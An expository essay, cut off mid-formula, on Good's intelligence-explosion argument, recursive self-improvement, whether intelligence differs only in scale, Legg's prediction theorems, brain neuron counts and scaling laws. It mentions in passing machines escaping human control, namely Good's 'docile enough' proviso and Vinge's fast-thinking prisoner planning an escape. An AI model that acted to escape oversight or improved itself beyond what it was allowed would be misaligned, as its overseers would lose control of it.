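# Is intelligence a matter of scale, and would machines that design their successors keep getting smarter?

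## The argument that smarter machines would design smarter machines

In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines designs a smarter one, and machine intelligence quickly rises far above human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) and made the argument that most later writers start from. People often combine this argument with the scale claim, which holds that intelligence rests on simple processes and that more and less intelligent systems differ only in how much of those processes they have. A person can accept either idea and reject the other.

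### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument itself takes up one sentence of the paper. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
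4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so on.

Good concluded that human intelligence would be "left far behind" and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The definition compares the machine with people, so it implies that the machine would design better machines than any human engineer could. Showing that it could design a machine better than itself requires another step, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it can design a better machine than people can, it can also design one better than itself.

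The repetition in step 4 is harder to justify. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left it implicit that one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Because a machine designed the second machine, comparing it with people no longer shows that it can design something smarter than itself. The argument now needs a general rule that any system more intelligent than another can design something more intelligent than the other's best design. If the rule holds, the chain continues, because the second machine is smarter than the first and can therefore outdo anything the first could design, including the second machine itself. Good does not defend this rule in his paragraph, and much of the later dispute is about whether it holds.

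Chalmers also rebuilt the argument with a more modest conclusion, a very large gain in intelligence rather than an infinite one. Chalmers uses AI+ for artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and AI++ for intelligence at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports one premise, that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. The conclusion holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for a disaster, a lack of inclination or someone's active prevention that stops a machine from designing a better one when it could. The argument also assumes that the intelligence of different systems can be compared, which Chalmers acknowledges is a simplification.

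Good had been working towards the 1965 version for some years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine costing perhaps $100 million that people would use to design an even better one. Good thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it came near a "critical size", and so expected only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That date was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it.

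### Models, training and compute

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that would learn from reward and correction, much as a child does. Today's leading systems contain large neural networks, but they don't use the miniature radio transmitters that Good proposed to connect the network.

An AI model, in current usage, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers set these through training rather than by hand. During training, a computer repeatedly tries the model on examples, measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes the usual sequence. Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of human-made data. They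 then tune it in several further stages, some of which reward the model for succeeding at tasks, and after that the parameters stay fixed. Ordinary software around the model gives it tools, memory and a way of organising its work.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. In this field, the word covers the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters and, loosely, the design of the network. Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that give the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute.

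Models can be improved with more compute or better algorithms, and Genewein and colleagues give rough figures for both. Each year, compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times and spending on chips about 2.5 times, so total compute has grown nearly fourfold. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, or six on a more recent estimate. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". At the threefold rate, a laboratory that bought no new chips for a year would gain about as much from better algorithms as it would from tripling its stock of chips.

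### What counts as self-design

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes itself or its successor better at making further improvements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from Good to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work on "seed AI" in the 2000s distinguished between increasing a system's ability to improve and only raising its performance at tasks.

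Good's argument applies whether a machine improves itself or builds a separate successor, although the "self" in "self-improvement" suggests one program editing its own code. Good allowed for both routes, replying to the worry that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement by saying that it could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has a formal proof that the change is beneficial. Good's argument also applies if the designer is a whole research organisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers in which each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next.

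Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ widely on how much of the work the AI must do. Ord includes cases in which people still do almost everything, and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Recursive self-improvement has therefore already begun by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's, and the two don't disagree about the facts.

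However the work is divided, the improvements have to feed back into the process that produces them. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to a system. A system can keep getting better at its tasks while its improver stays the same. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman play by learning from games against itself. Better play gave it better games to learn from, which Genewein and colleagues count as recursive improvement through data. But its underlying design stayed fixed, and skill at Go did not make it any better at designing Go programs.

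*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a usable test. A system must help build a successor that is better at making improvements, meaning that the successor needs less work for the next gain of similar size or gets a bigger gain from the same resources. Each later successor must do the same. A company whose models write most of its code has shown that they help build their successors, but it still has to show that each new model makes the next one easier to improve.

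### Four claims that are often run together

Discussions of Good's argument tend to mix four claims:

- Intelligence differs only in scale.
- A smarter system is a better designer of intelligent systems.
- Each generation is smarter than the last.
- The rise is unlimited, or it gets ever faster.

In his paragraph, Good argues from the claim about designers to the claim about generations. He adds the claim about speed with the word "explosion", but gives no separate reason for it.

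Each of the last three can fail while the one before it holds. A machine may be a better designer than its predecessor and still not be good enough to produce a machine smarter than itself. Each generation may also be smarter than the last without intelligence ever rising far. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale and successive gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, every machine beats the one before and none ever reaches 120. To conclude that intelligence would rise very far, one needs a further assumption about the size of the gains, such as the one Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. How fast it rises depends on how long each generation takes as well as on how much it adds. Genewein and colleagues think recursive improvement might explode, taper out fairly quickly or do anything in between, and note that there is no historical precedent to forecast from.

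Good believed something close to the scale claim, though it is not a premise of his 1965 argument. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he wrote that the hard part is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby could probably be built at many times the expense, and adding a small percentage to the cost would raise it to the level of the baby Newton. Similarly, he wrote in the 1965 paper that if people could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, it could probably be made ultraintelligent "at double the cost".

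If scale is all that matters, the way to get a smarter machine is always to build a larger one. People with enough money could do that without a smart machine's help, so having smarter designers would make little difference. Progress would be limited by resources. As an invented example, suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds one equal step of intelligence, and compute grows fourfold a year. Each step then takes about 1.7 years, and the tenth requires ten billion times the starting compute. Intelligence rises steadily, without speeding up, for as long as somebody can supply the chips and electricity. A smarter machine would change the pace only by making compute cheaper or more plentiful, or by finding ways to need less of it.

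Now suppose that each step needs a new design. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life, though a cleverly rewired dog's mind might be different. If intelligence is like that, money cannot buy the next step directly, because nobody knows yet what to build. Progress is limited by invention and depends on whether smarter systems are good enough at it. In the failure Vinge described, people cannot automate the design work behind better hardware, so its performance levels off and the world is left with very powerful machines and no way to improve them further.

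Anthropic considers two limits that might stall current progress. Chips, electricity or data connections might run short, or scaling might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then depend on a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure is still following its upward curve. That is reasonable evidence about the near future, but weaker evidence about steps that nobody has tried.

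In practice the two limits overlap, because scale has needed invention. Genewein and colleagues observe that giving brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess, and that the gains have come from more efficient search. By their account, though, algorithmic efficiency grows largely through many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the order of the Transformer. Anthropic describes the daily work in similar terms, as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If most of the invention is of this sort, many competent machines could supply a good deal of it even if none of them was a genius.

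Good's own writing includes both scale and invention. In the 1962 essay, people teach the machine how it is built and then ask it for a successor that is larger and also "far more economical". In a note to the essay, Good raises the possibility that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, would run into organisational problems it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can. He thought there were better explanations for the limits of human intelligence, and that machine intelligence probably had no ceiling.

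The main objection to Good's argument, already debated in 1998, is that design difficulty, the ability or work needed to design a system of a given intelligence, may grow faster than the designers' ability. Each machine could then be smarter than the one before but have more trouble designing its own successor, so self-improvement would level off.

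## What it means to say that intelligence differs only in scale

The scale claim has two parts, that the processes are simple and that only their amount differs, and either can be true without the other. A brain might have hundreds of specialised components and still get smarter whenever all of them get bigger. Two systems might also use the same learning rule, one short enough to fit on a page, and differ in intelligence because one had a better teacher.

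The strict version of the scale claim is that all intelligent systems share one design, simple enough to describe briefly, and differ only in the amount of a single quantity. A lizard, a baby and a machine far more intelligent than people would then differ only in that amount. Good's remarks about the lizard and the baby Newton come close to this view. But people who talk about scale have had different quantities in mind, including speed, size, memory, experience and the number of minds at work.

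### Faster, bigger or more numerous

Speed is the easiest to analyse. A mind that runs a thousand times faster does in one hour what the original does in a thousand hours. If the original would never solve a problem however long it worked, the fast copy won't either. Vinge called this kind of gain "weak superhumanity". It could still matter a great deal, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would have the equivalent of a million years to plan an escape for every year that passed.

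Vinge's very fast dog was meant to show that "strong superhumanity" takes more than speed. In a 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, the philosopher Max More added that such a dog still cannot play chess, solve differential equations or direct a film. Nobody can run the experiment, but for speed alone the conclusion is hard to dispute. Someone who thinks that intelligence depends on size or experience can accept the example without changing their view. The imagined dog keeps a dog's brain and memory, so it presumably forgets most of its thousand years, and it spends them living as a dog.

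Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, considered increasing memory as well as speed. Suppose engineers can model the intelligence of a small insect, and forty years later they have a million times the memory and processing speed. Chislenko expected them to end up with a great many very fast insects. He thought anything better would need better design methods, which would have to be invented by slow human beings or evolve automatically.

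Chislenko's warning is right if the insect's design has no use for the extra memory. A thermostat, for example, would work no better with a million times the memory. Other designs do improve with more memory or computing power, though sometimes only a little. A chess position offers roughly 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play does 35 times the work for each extra move by either side that it looks ahead. With a million times the computing power, it can look slightly less than four moves further ahead. It becomes a better player with no change to its program, but not a million times better. For designs that can use more resources, the question is how much each increase improves them.

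Adding more minds is another kind of scaling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, says that a collective is especially good at tasks that divide into parts, and that it improves by gaining members or organising them better. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says that corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, although Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful. The economist Robin Hanson draws a sceptical conclusion from the same comparison, arguing in a podcast with Richard Hanania, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), that firms are already superintelligences of a sort and improve only slowly.

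There is also a trade-off between the size of brains and their number. Foresight Institute's *The Black Box Fallacy* asks whether the same resources would do more as one big brain or two small ones. It notes that evolution typically settles at some point on many smaller brains, and guesses by analogy that machine minds will not go very far above the human level. It accepts that the best size may differ with other materials and costs.

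Bostrom's third kind, quality superintelligence, can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, though it need not be faster than they are. The strict claim that intelligence differs only in scale has to treat quality as the visible effect of having a lot more of something, not as a separate kind of difference.

### Whether all general reasoners can grasp the same things

One argument for that view comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program any other computer can, given enough time and tape. A person with pencil and paper can also follow any program step by step, so people seem to be universal in this sense.

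Damien Sullivan, who also took part in the 1998 discussion, concluded that a superhuman mind could differ from a human one only as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes, or a fast processor from a slow one. He saw no reason to believe that a mind above the human level would differ in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. On this view, all undamaged people and all other thinking beings can understand the same things given time and data. Sullivan called the thesis very vague and added that he might never know if it was wrong.

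Sullivan accepts one break in the scale, between systems that can reason about anything and systems that cannot. Dogs are in the second group, so Sullivan can agree with Vinge about the fast dog. Good's version has no such break, and added expense is enough to get from the lizard to Newton. People who agree that intelligence is a matter of scale can therefore disagree about whether scaling up a lizard's mind far enough would produce a human one.

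For systems above the break, universality establishes only what they could compute with unlimited time and memory. At one step a second, a person would need about 32 million years to work through a program of 10^15 steps, which is a small job for a modern computer. A person could also follow the steps without understanding them. Someone who executed a chess program by hand would play excellent chess but might not know why any of the moves were good.

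The comparison of processors also leaves out the software. Suppose two universal computers with the same speed and memory have to add up all the whole numbers from 1 to 10^18. One adds them in turn at a billion a second and finishes in about 32 years. The other uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 and needs only three operations, so it finishes sooner because its method is better. If minds can differ like that, the difference in quality is real even though it shows up as a saving of time, and no affordable amount of hardware would make up for it.

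### Whether there is one scale to be on

Chalmers's simplifying assumption that the intelligence of different systems can be compared is in dispute. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs intelligence on its vertical axis. They treat general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, and they argue that any way of weighting all the goals and environments to produce one number would be arbitrary. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula would give it a very different score.

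Scott Alexander replies to an earlier version of this worry in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He argues that strength is not a single quantity either, but Mike Tyson is still stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at almost any test of strength. Scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, nearly as closely as grip strength in a person's two hands, which correlates at 0.76. Alexander concludes that "intelligence" is about as useful a word as "strength", and that neither can settle a comparison between near equals who are good at different things.

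The human correlations are weak evidence about machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a high IQ score may go along with wider abilities in humans but not in language models. But Good's argument doesn't need an exact scale. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, answers "No" but adds that people still outclass chimpanzees. Good mainly needs a narrower comparison, of how well each machine designs other machines.

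The strict scale claim is easier to challenge. If two systems differed only in scale, and greater scale never made a system worse at anything, the larger system would do at least as well as the smaller one at every task. So if each of two systems beats the other at some task, they must also differ in some other way, either in design or in what they have learned. A person and a chess program are such a pair. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman performance with errors that few people would make.

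### Simple learner, complicated mind

Alan Turing made the classic case for simplicity in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed that programmers imitate a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He hoped there was so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, and he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child.

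Yudkowsky took the opposite view in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), describing intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". Its parts depend on one another as the organs of a body do, and an animal that loses its heart dies rather than becoming slightly less efficient. Yudkowsky blamed many of AI's early failures on "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain intelligence as a few equations explain much of physics. Evolution built the mind by adding to whatever was already there, a process that doesn't favor simple and general designs.

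Hanson reached a similar conclusion by comparing minds to cities, whose parts depend on each other so intricately that gradual improvement works best. The essay *How far can AI jump?* asks why intelligence should have a single principle at all. According to *The greater a technology's complexity, the more slowly it improves?*, an online post that quotes both, the essay answers that being able to imagine an all-powerful principle is no evidence that one exists. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but not evidence against such a principle.

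One argument in Yudkowsky's paper partly supports Good. Suppose an organ needs five genes that vary independently, and each is present in a fifth of the population. Only one individual in 3,125 would have the whole organ, so complicated organs that need many genes are nearly always common to a whole species. Newton is therefore unlikely to have had some intricate component that the average person lacks. The difference is more likely a matter of amounts and fine adjustments, as Good supposed when he treated the step from baby to baby Newton as easy. The argument doesn't support his view that the step from lizard to baby is also easy, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to add components in between.

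Turing and Yudkowsky disagree less than they appear to, because Turing was describing a mind that learns and Yudkowsky was mostly describing a finished one. A short procedure can produce a very complicated system if it has enough to learn from. In Turing's notebook analogy, most of the adult mind is what has been written on the pages, and he remarked that for his purposes mechanism and writing were almost the same thing.

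*35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* puts the information in the human genome at a few billion bits, some of which have nothing to do with the brain. Yudkowsky puts the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, at a hundred trillion in the brain. Even at one bit per synapse, a list of their states would be tens of thousands of times longer than the genome. The genome therefore cannot specify the connections one by one, so they must come from rules of growth and years of experience.

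Today's AI systems fit the same description, because the training procedure is very short compared with the list of parameters it produces. Training with a narrow goal can also produce broad abilities. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* suggests that a powerful enough model trained only to recognise handwriting could, given enough handwritten treatises, hold a philosophical conversation in handwriting, because predicting the next word of an argument requires some grasp of the argument.

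Yudkowsky's diagnosis of the field therefore looks wrong now. He thought that relying mainly on one general method would keep failing, but that approach has produced the most capable systems so far. His description of finished minds looks more accurate, since nobody thinks that a trained network is simple inside. The scale claim survives only as a claim about learners, that one short procedure will produce more intelligence whenever it gets more compute and data. Even Alexander, who describes brains and AI models as blobs of neural network that work better when they are bigger, adds that someone has to arrange the blob "in a mildly clever way".

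### The best possible predictor, and why nobody can run it

Mathematicians can ask precisely how simple a powerful learner could be for one task, predicting the next symbol in a sequence. Prediction is only part of intelligence, but a system needs to predict the results of its actions to choose well among them.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string on some fixed universal computer. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a short program can print them. So do the first million binary digits of pi, although they look random. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program does much better than listing them. Switching to another universal computer changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. For an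 infinite sequence, the measure is the length of the shortest program that keeps printing it forever.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction on this basis. It starts with every program that could have produced the symbols seen so far. To favour simpler explanations, it halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It then combines the programs' predictions of the next symbol according to their weights. As more symbols arrive, it discards any program that predicted one wrongly.

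Solomonoff proved that his method, Solomonoff induction, predicts well for any source of data that a computer could simulate. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that the expected total of its squared errors over an infinite sequence is finite, with a bound that depends on the complexity of the source. Marcus Hutter later made Solomonoff induction the learning part of a mathematical model of an ideal agent, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

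If there is a single powerful principle of intelligence, this looks like it, and it can be stated in a paragraph. But no computer can carry it out exactly. To collect the votes, a computer would have to determine which programs will eventually produce another symbol and which will run forever without producing one, and no general procedure can do that. A computer can only approximate the result, and in general we can't tell how close the approximation is.

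### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no other predictor is at once nearly as general, equally short and possible to run. He considers sequences of zeros and ones that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and always answers 0 or 1. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

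The proof starts by building an infinite sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the symbols before it. If a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor is wrong every time, even though the pattern is simple enough for a child to continue.

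The program that writes the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a few lines that flip its answers, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It cannot learn its own defeating sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. The predictor must therefore have a complexity of about n bits or more. For example, a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must be at least about a million bits long, even in its shortest form.

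Legg also shows that a predictor of roughly this length is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and bases its predictions on one that agrees with the data. To determine when to stop waiting for the rest, it needs a built-in count of the programs that never stop producing symbols. That single number takes about n bits to write down and accounts for nearly all the complexity that the theorem requires. It is extremely hard to find, but it has little in common with the interlocking organs that Yudkowsky had in mind.

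A second theorem of Legg's shows that any consistent system of axioms has a complexity threshold. For any level above the threshold, the axioms can't be used to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. For reasonable choices of axioms and computer, Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text. He concludes that the search for very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

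### Whether data can supply the complexity

Learning could make a short program more complex, but it would not help the program predict the sequence that defeats it. Legg's assumptions already allow for learning, since the predictor may read and remember as much of the sequence as it likes. But the predictor's own guesses generate the defeating sequence, so everything in it follows from the predictor and a few lines of code. Even a billion symbols of it contain almost no information that the predictor did not start with.

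A short learning procedure can produce a predictor that meets the requirement of Legg's theorem if it learns from outside data. Suppose developers run a short training program on a large library and then freeze the result. The frozen predictor can be as complex as the program and the library together, and the theorem applies to that total. Meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee ability, because a library of coin tosses would add as many bits as a library of science without improving the predictor's predictions. The frozen predictor will also have its own defeating sequence, about as complex as itself.

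Another result in Legg's paper weakens the argument, made by a reader in the comments on *The greater a technology's complexity, the more slowly it improves?*, that the theorem is the reason intelligence has no single simple principle. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can compute in fewer than 2^n steps, which covers any sequence that anyone could generate in practice. The sequences that require a complex predictor are, in his words, "practically impossible to compute". If the world contains no such sequences, the theorem does not show that a mind needs great complexity to learn it.

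The short predictor is simple, but it needs a vast amount of computation. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. For a sequence of only 100 symbols, that is about 6 × 10^60 steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second around 10^35 years.

So simple learners that can eventually learn anything feasible exist, but they are useless in practice. The scale claim has to be about learners that can manage with the data and computing power available, and Legg's theorem doesn't cover those. Legg notes that limiting the predictor's resources and asking how quickly it learns would require "a much more difficult analysis". Built-in structure can make up for missing data, and the two best learners known, children and AI models, rely on structure and data to different degrees. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* describes a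 child's learning as far more sophisticated than any procedure for training AI, and attributes this to long refinement by evolution, while the AI model gets vastly more data. Neither is close to the shortest possible learner, and no theorem yet gives the least structure that a practical learner needs.

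## Evidence from brains and from trained networks

Legg's theorems don't establish how much built-in structure a practical learner needs, so the evidence has to come from existing learners. Brains vary widely in size, but a bigger brain usually belongs to a different species, which differs in other ways too. Developers can change the size of an artificial neural network while keeping its design the same.

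### Counting neurons

Biologists used to compare brains by weight or volume. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* explains that they assumed all mammalian brains were scaled versions of one model, so that size would indicate how many cells a brain had. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quick way to count the cells instead, which *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes. Researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly mixed, then stain small samples and count the nuclei under a microscope. A second stain marks a protein found in nearly all neurons but not in other cells. From these samples, researchers calculate the number of neurons in the whole structure.

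In 2009 Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that four human brains had an average of 86 billion neurons, somewhat fewer than the 100 billion given in many textbooks. About 16 billion were in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that does most of the processing for perception, planning and language. Another 69 billion were in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back that helps control movement.

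The counts also showed that the number of neurons grows with brain mass at different rates in different mammals. Between the marmoset and the owl monkey, brain mass doubles and the number of neurons roughly doubles too, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. In rodents, doubling brain mass adds only 60% more neurons, because the neurons also get bigger. If both rules held over a thousandfold increase in mass, the primate would have a thousand times as many neurons and the rodent only about a hundred times as many. A rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

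The human brain is ordinary by the primate scaling rules. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass and the volumes of grey and white matter expected for its number of neurons. Its share of neurons in the cortex is also normal for a primate, and not the highest. Only its total number of neurons stands out, at about three times that of gorillas and orangutans according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, which describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain.

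This is the best biological evidence for the scale claim, because the most capable animal seems to have a standard primate brain with more neurons in it. But counting nuclei in a liquid cannot show how the neurons were connected or how long the brain kept learning, so two brains with the same count could differ a great deal in design.

There is also some experimental evidence from lines of guppies bred for larger or smaller brains. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) reported that relative brain mass differed by more than 15% between the lines, with a corresponding difference in the number of neurons. Earlier tests had found cognitive differences between the lines. So breeding for brain size can add neurons and change cognitive ability within a few generations, at least in guppies.

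### Larger brains that are not smarter

Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. A brown bear's brain is about ten times the size of a cat's but has roughly the same number of neurons in its cortex.

Biologists once tried to keep brain size as a measure of intelligence by adjusting for body size. Across mammals, brain mass grows as about the ¾ power of body mass, so an animal 16 times heavier typically has a brain eight times heavier. People rank highest relative to that prediction, with brains 7.5 times the expected size, compared with 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins and 0.5 for oxen. Counting neurons seemed better, but in 2014 Herculano-Houzel's group found that an African elephant's brain had 257 billion, three times the human figure. Nearly 98% of them were in the cerebellum, and the elephant's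 cortex had 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number. Herculano-Houzel concluded that the neurons that matter for intelligence are those in the cortex.

That may be right, but researchers had by then changed the measure from brain mass to relative brain mass, then to neurons, and then to neurons in one part of the brain, each time after seeing which animals ranked highest. The latest measure also has a possible counterexample in the long-finned pilot whale. In 2014 Mortensen and colleagues counted cells in thin slices of tissue and estimated that the whale's neocortex has about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel's group had predicted only a few billion for whales, by extrapolating from their hoofed relatives. If the higher count is correct, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has noticed or intelligence also depends on something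 besides the number of cortical neurons.

Communication is a good candidate. Gerhard Roth, who with Ursula Dicke reviewed the traits that predict intelligence across species, told Scientific American that only the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed at which they work correlate tightly with intelligence. Speed is harder to maintain in larger brains because their neurons are bigger and further apart. The fibres that connect them, the axons, have to be longer, so signals take longer to arrive. Thicker axons are faster, but doubling the width doubles the energy used and raises the speed by only about 40%, so doubling the speed takes about four times the energy. Wiring also takes up a larger share of a brain's volume as the brain grows.

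A bigger brain needs a different design. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse, and its neurons can't form enough connections to stay as closely linked. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that brains cope by dividing into specialised modules with few long connections between them. In his view, the many distinct areas of a large brain compensate for its size and don't show that the animal is smarter. Good feared a similar problem when he wrote about the difficulty of organising a brain with too many neurons.

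The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy at rest. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* compares rodents, monkeys and people. In every species, the brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, and a human brain needs about 500 a day in total. Larger brains don't use more energy per neuron, but an animal with more neurons has to find more food. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that there is a hard limit on brain function and expects diminishing returns instead.

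Neanderthals are often cited as evidence that intelligence doesn't depend only on brain size, since their brains were at least as large as those of living people. Herculano-Houzel and Jon Kaas estimated from skull volumes that Neanderthals had about as many neurons too. If Neanderthals were much less intelligent than modern humans, the difference came from something other than brain size or the number of neurons. But archaeologists still disagree about how far Neanderthals fell short, if they did at all, so the example isn't decisive.

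Among living people, brain size is weakly related to intelligence. A 2015 review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, covering more than 8,000 people, found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ (0.24 squared). Martijn van den Heuvel's group found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. So Good was probably right that Newton's brain needed no major extra components, but adding a few per cent more of everything to an ordinary brain would not have reliably produced one like his.

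### A difference of degree or of kind

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between people and the higher animals, however great, is one of degree and not of kind. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accept that many animals can learn that two things look alike, but they think only people can reason about relations between relations, as in an analogy, where the things in one pair are related in the same way as the things in another.

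Experimenters test for something like analogical reasoning by showing an animal a card with two identical shapes, then rewarding it for choosing a card with a different pair of identical shapes over one whose shapes don't match. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two crows succeeded without training on that problem. Sceptics can reply that a bird might solve it by noticing how much variety each card contains, without grasping the analogy. The dispute is hard to settle because animals can pass nearly every such test in more than one way.

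Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) compared more than 100 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans with 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but roughly twice as well on social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger. These results suggest that much of the later gap between humans and apes comes from what children learn from other people, including the discoveries of earlier generations.

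A difference of degree in copying can produce what looks like a difference of kind. Suppose a skill passes from teacher to pupil ten times. If each pupil has a 50% chance of learning it properly, the skill survives all ten steps about once in a thousand attempts, so a population keeps losing its inventions. If the chance is 99%, the skill survives nine times in ten, and the population can build on what it has. So even if only people have cumulative culture, that doesn't show that their brains contain a new kind of mechanism. But a small change in design could equally have caused the improvement in copying, so Darwin could be right that human and animal minds differ in degree even if the scale claim is false.

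### What a scaling law says

Trained networks allow a cleaner test, because developers can measure how performance changes with size. The usual measure is loss, and a lower loss is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each correct token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

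A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the resources used in training. One widely used form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

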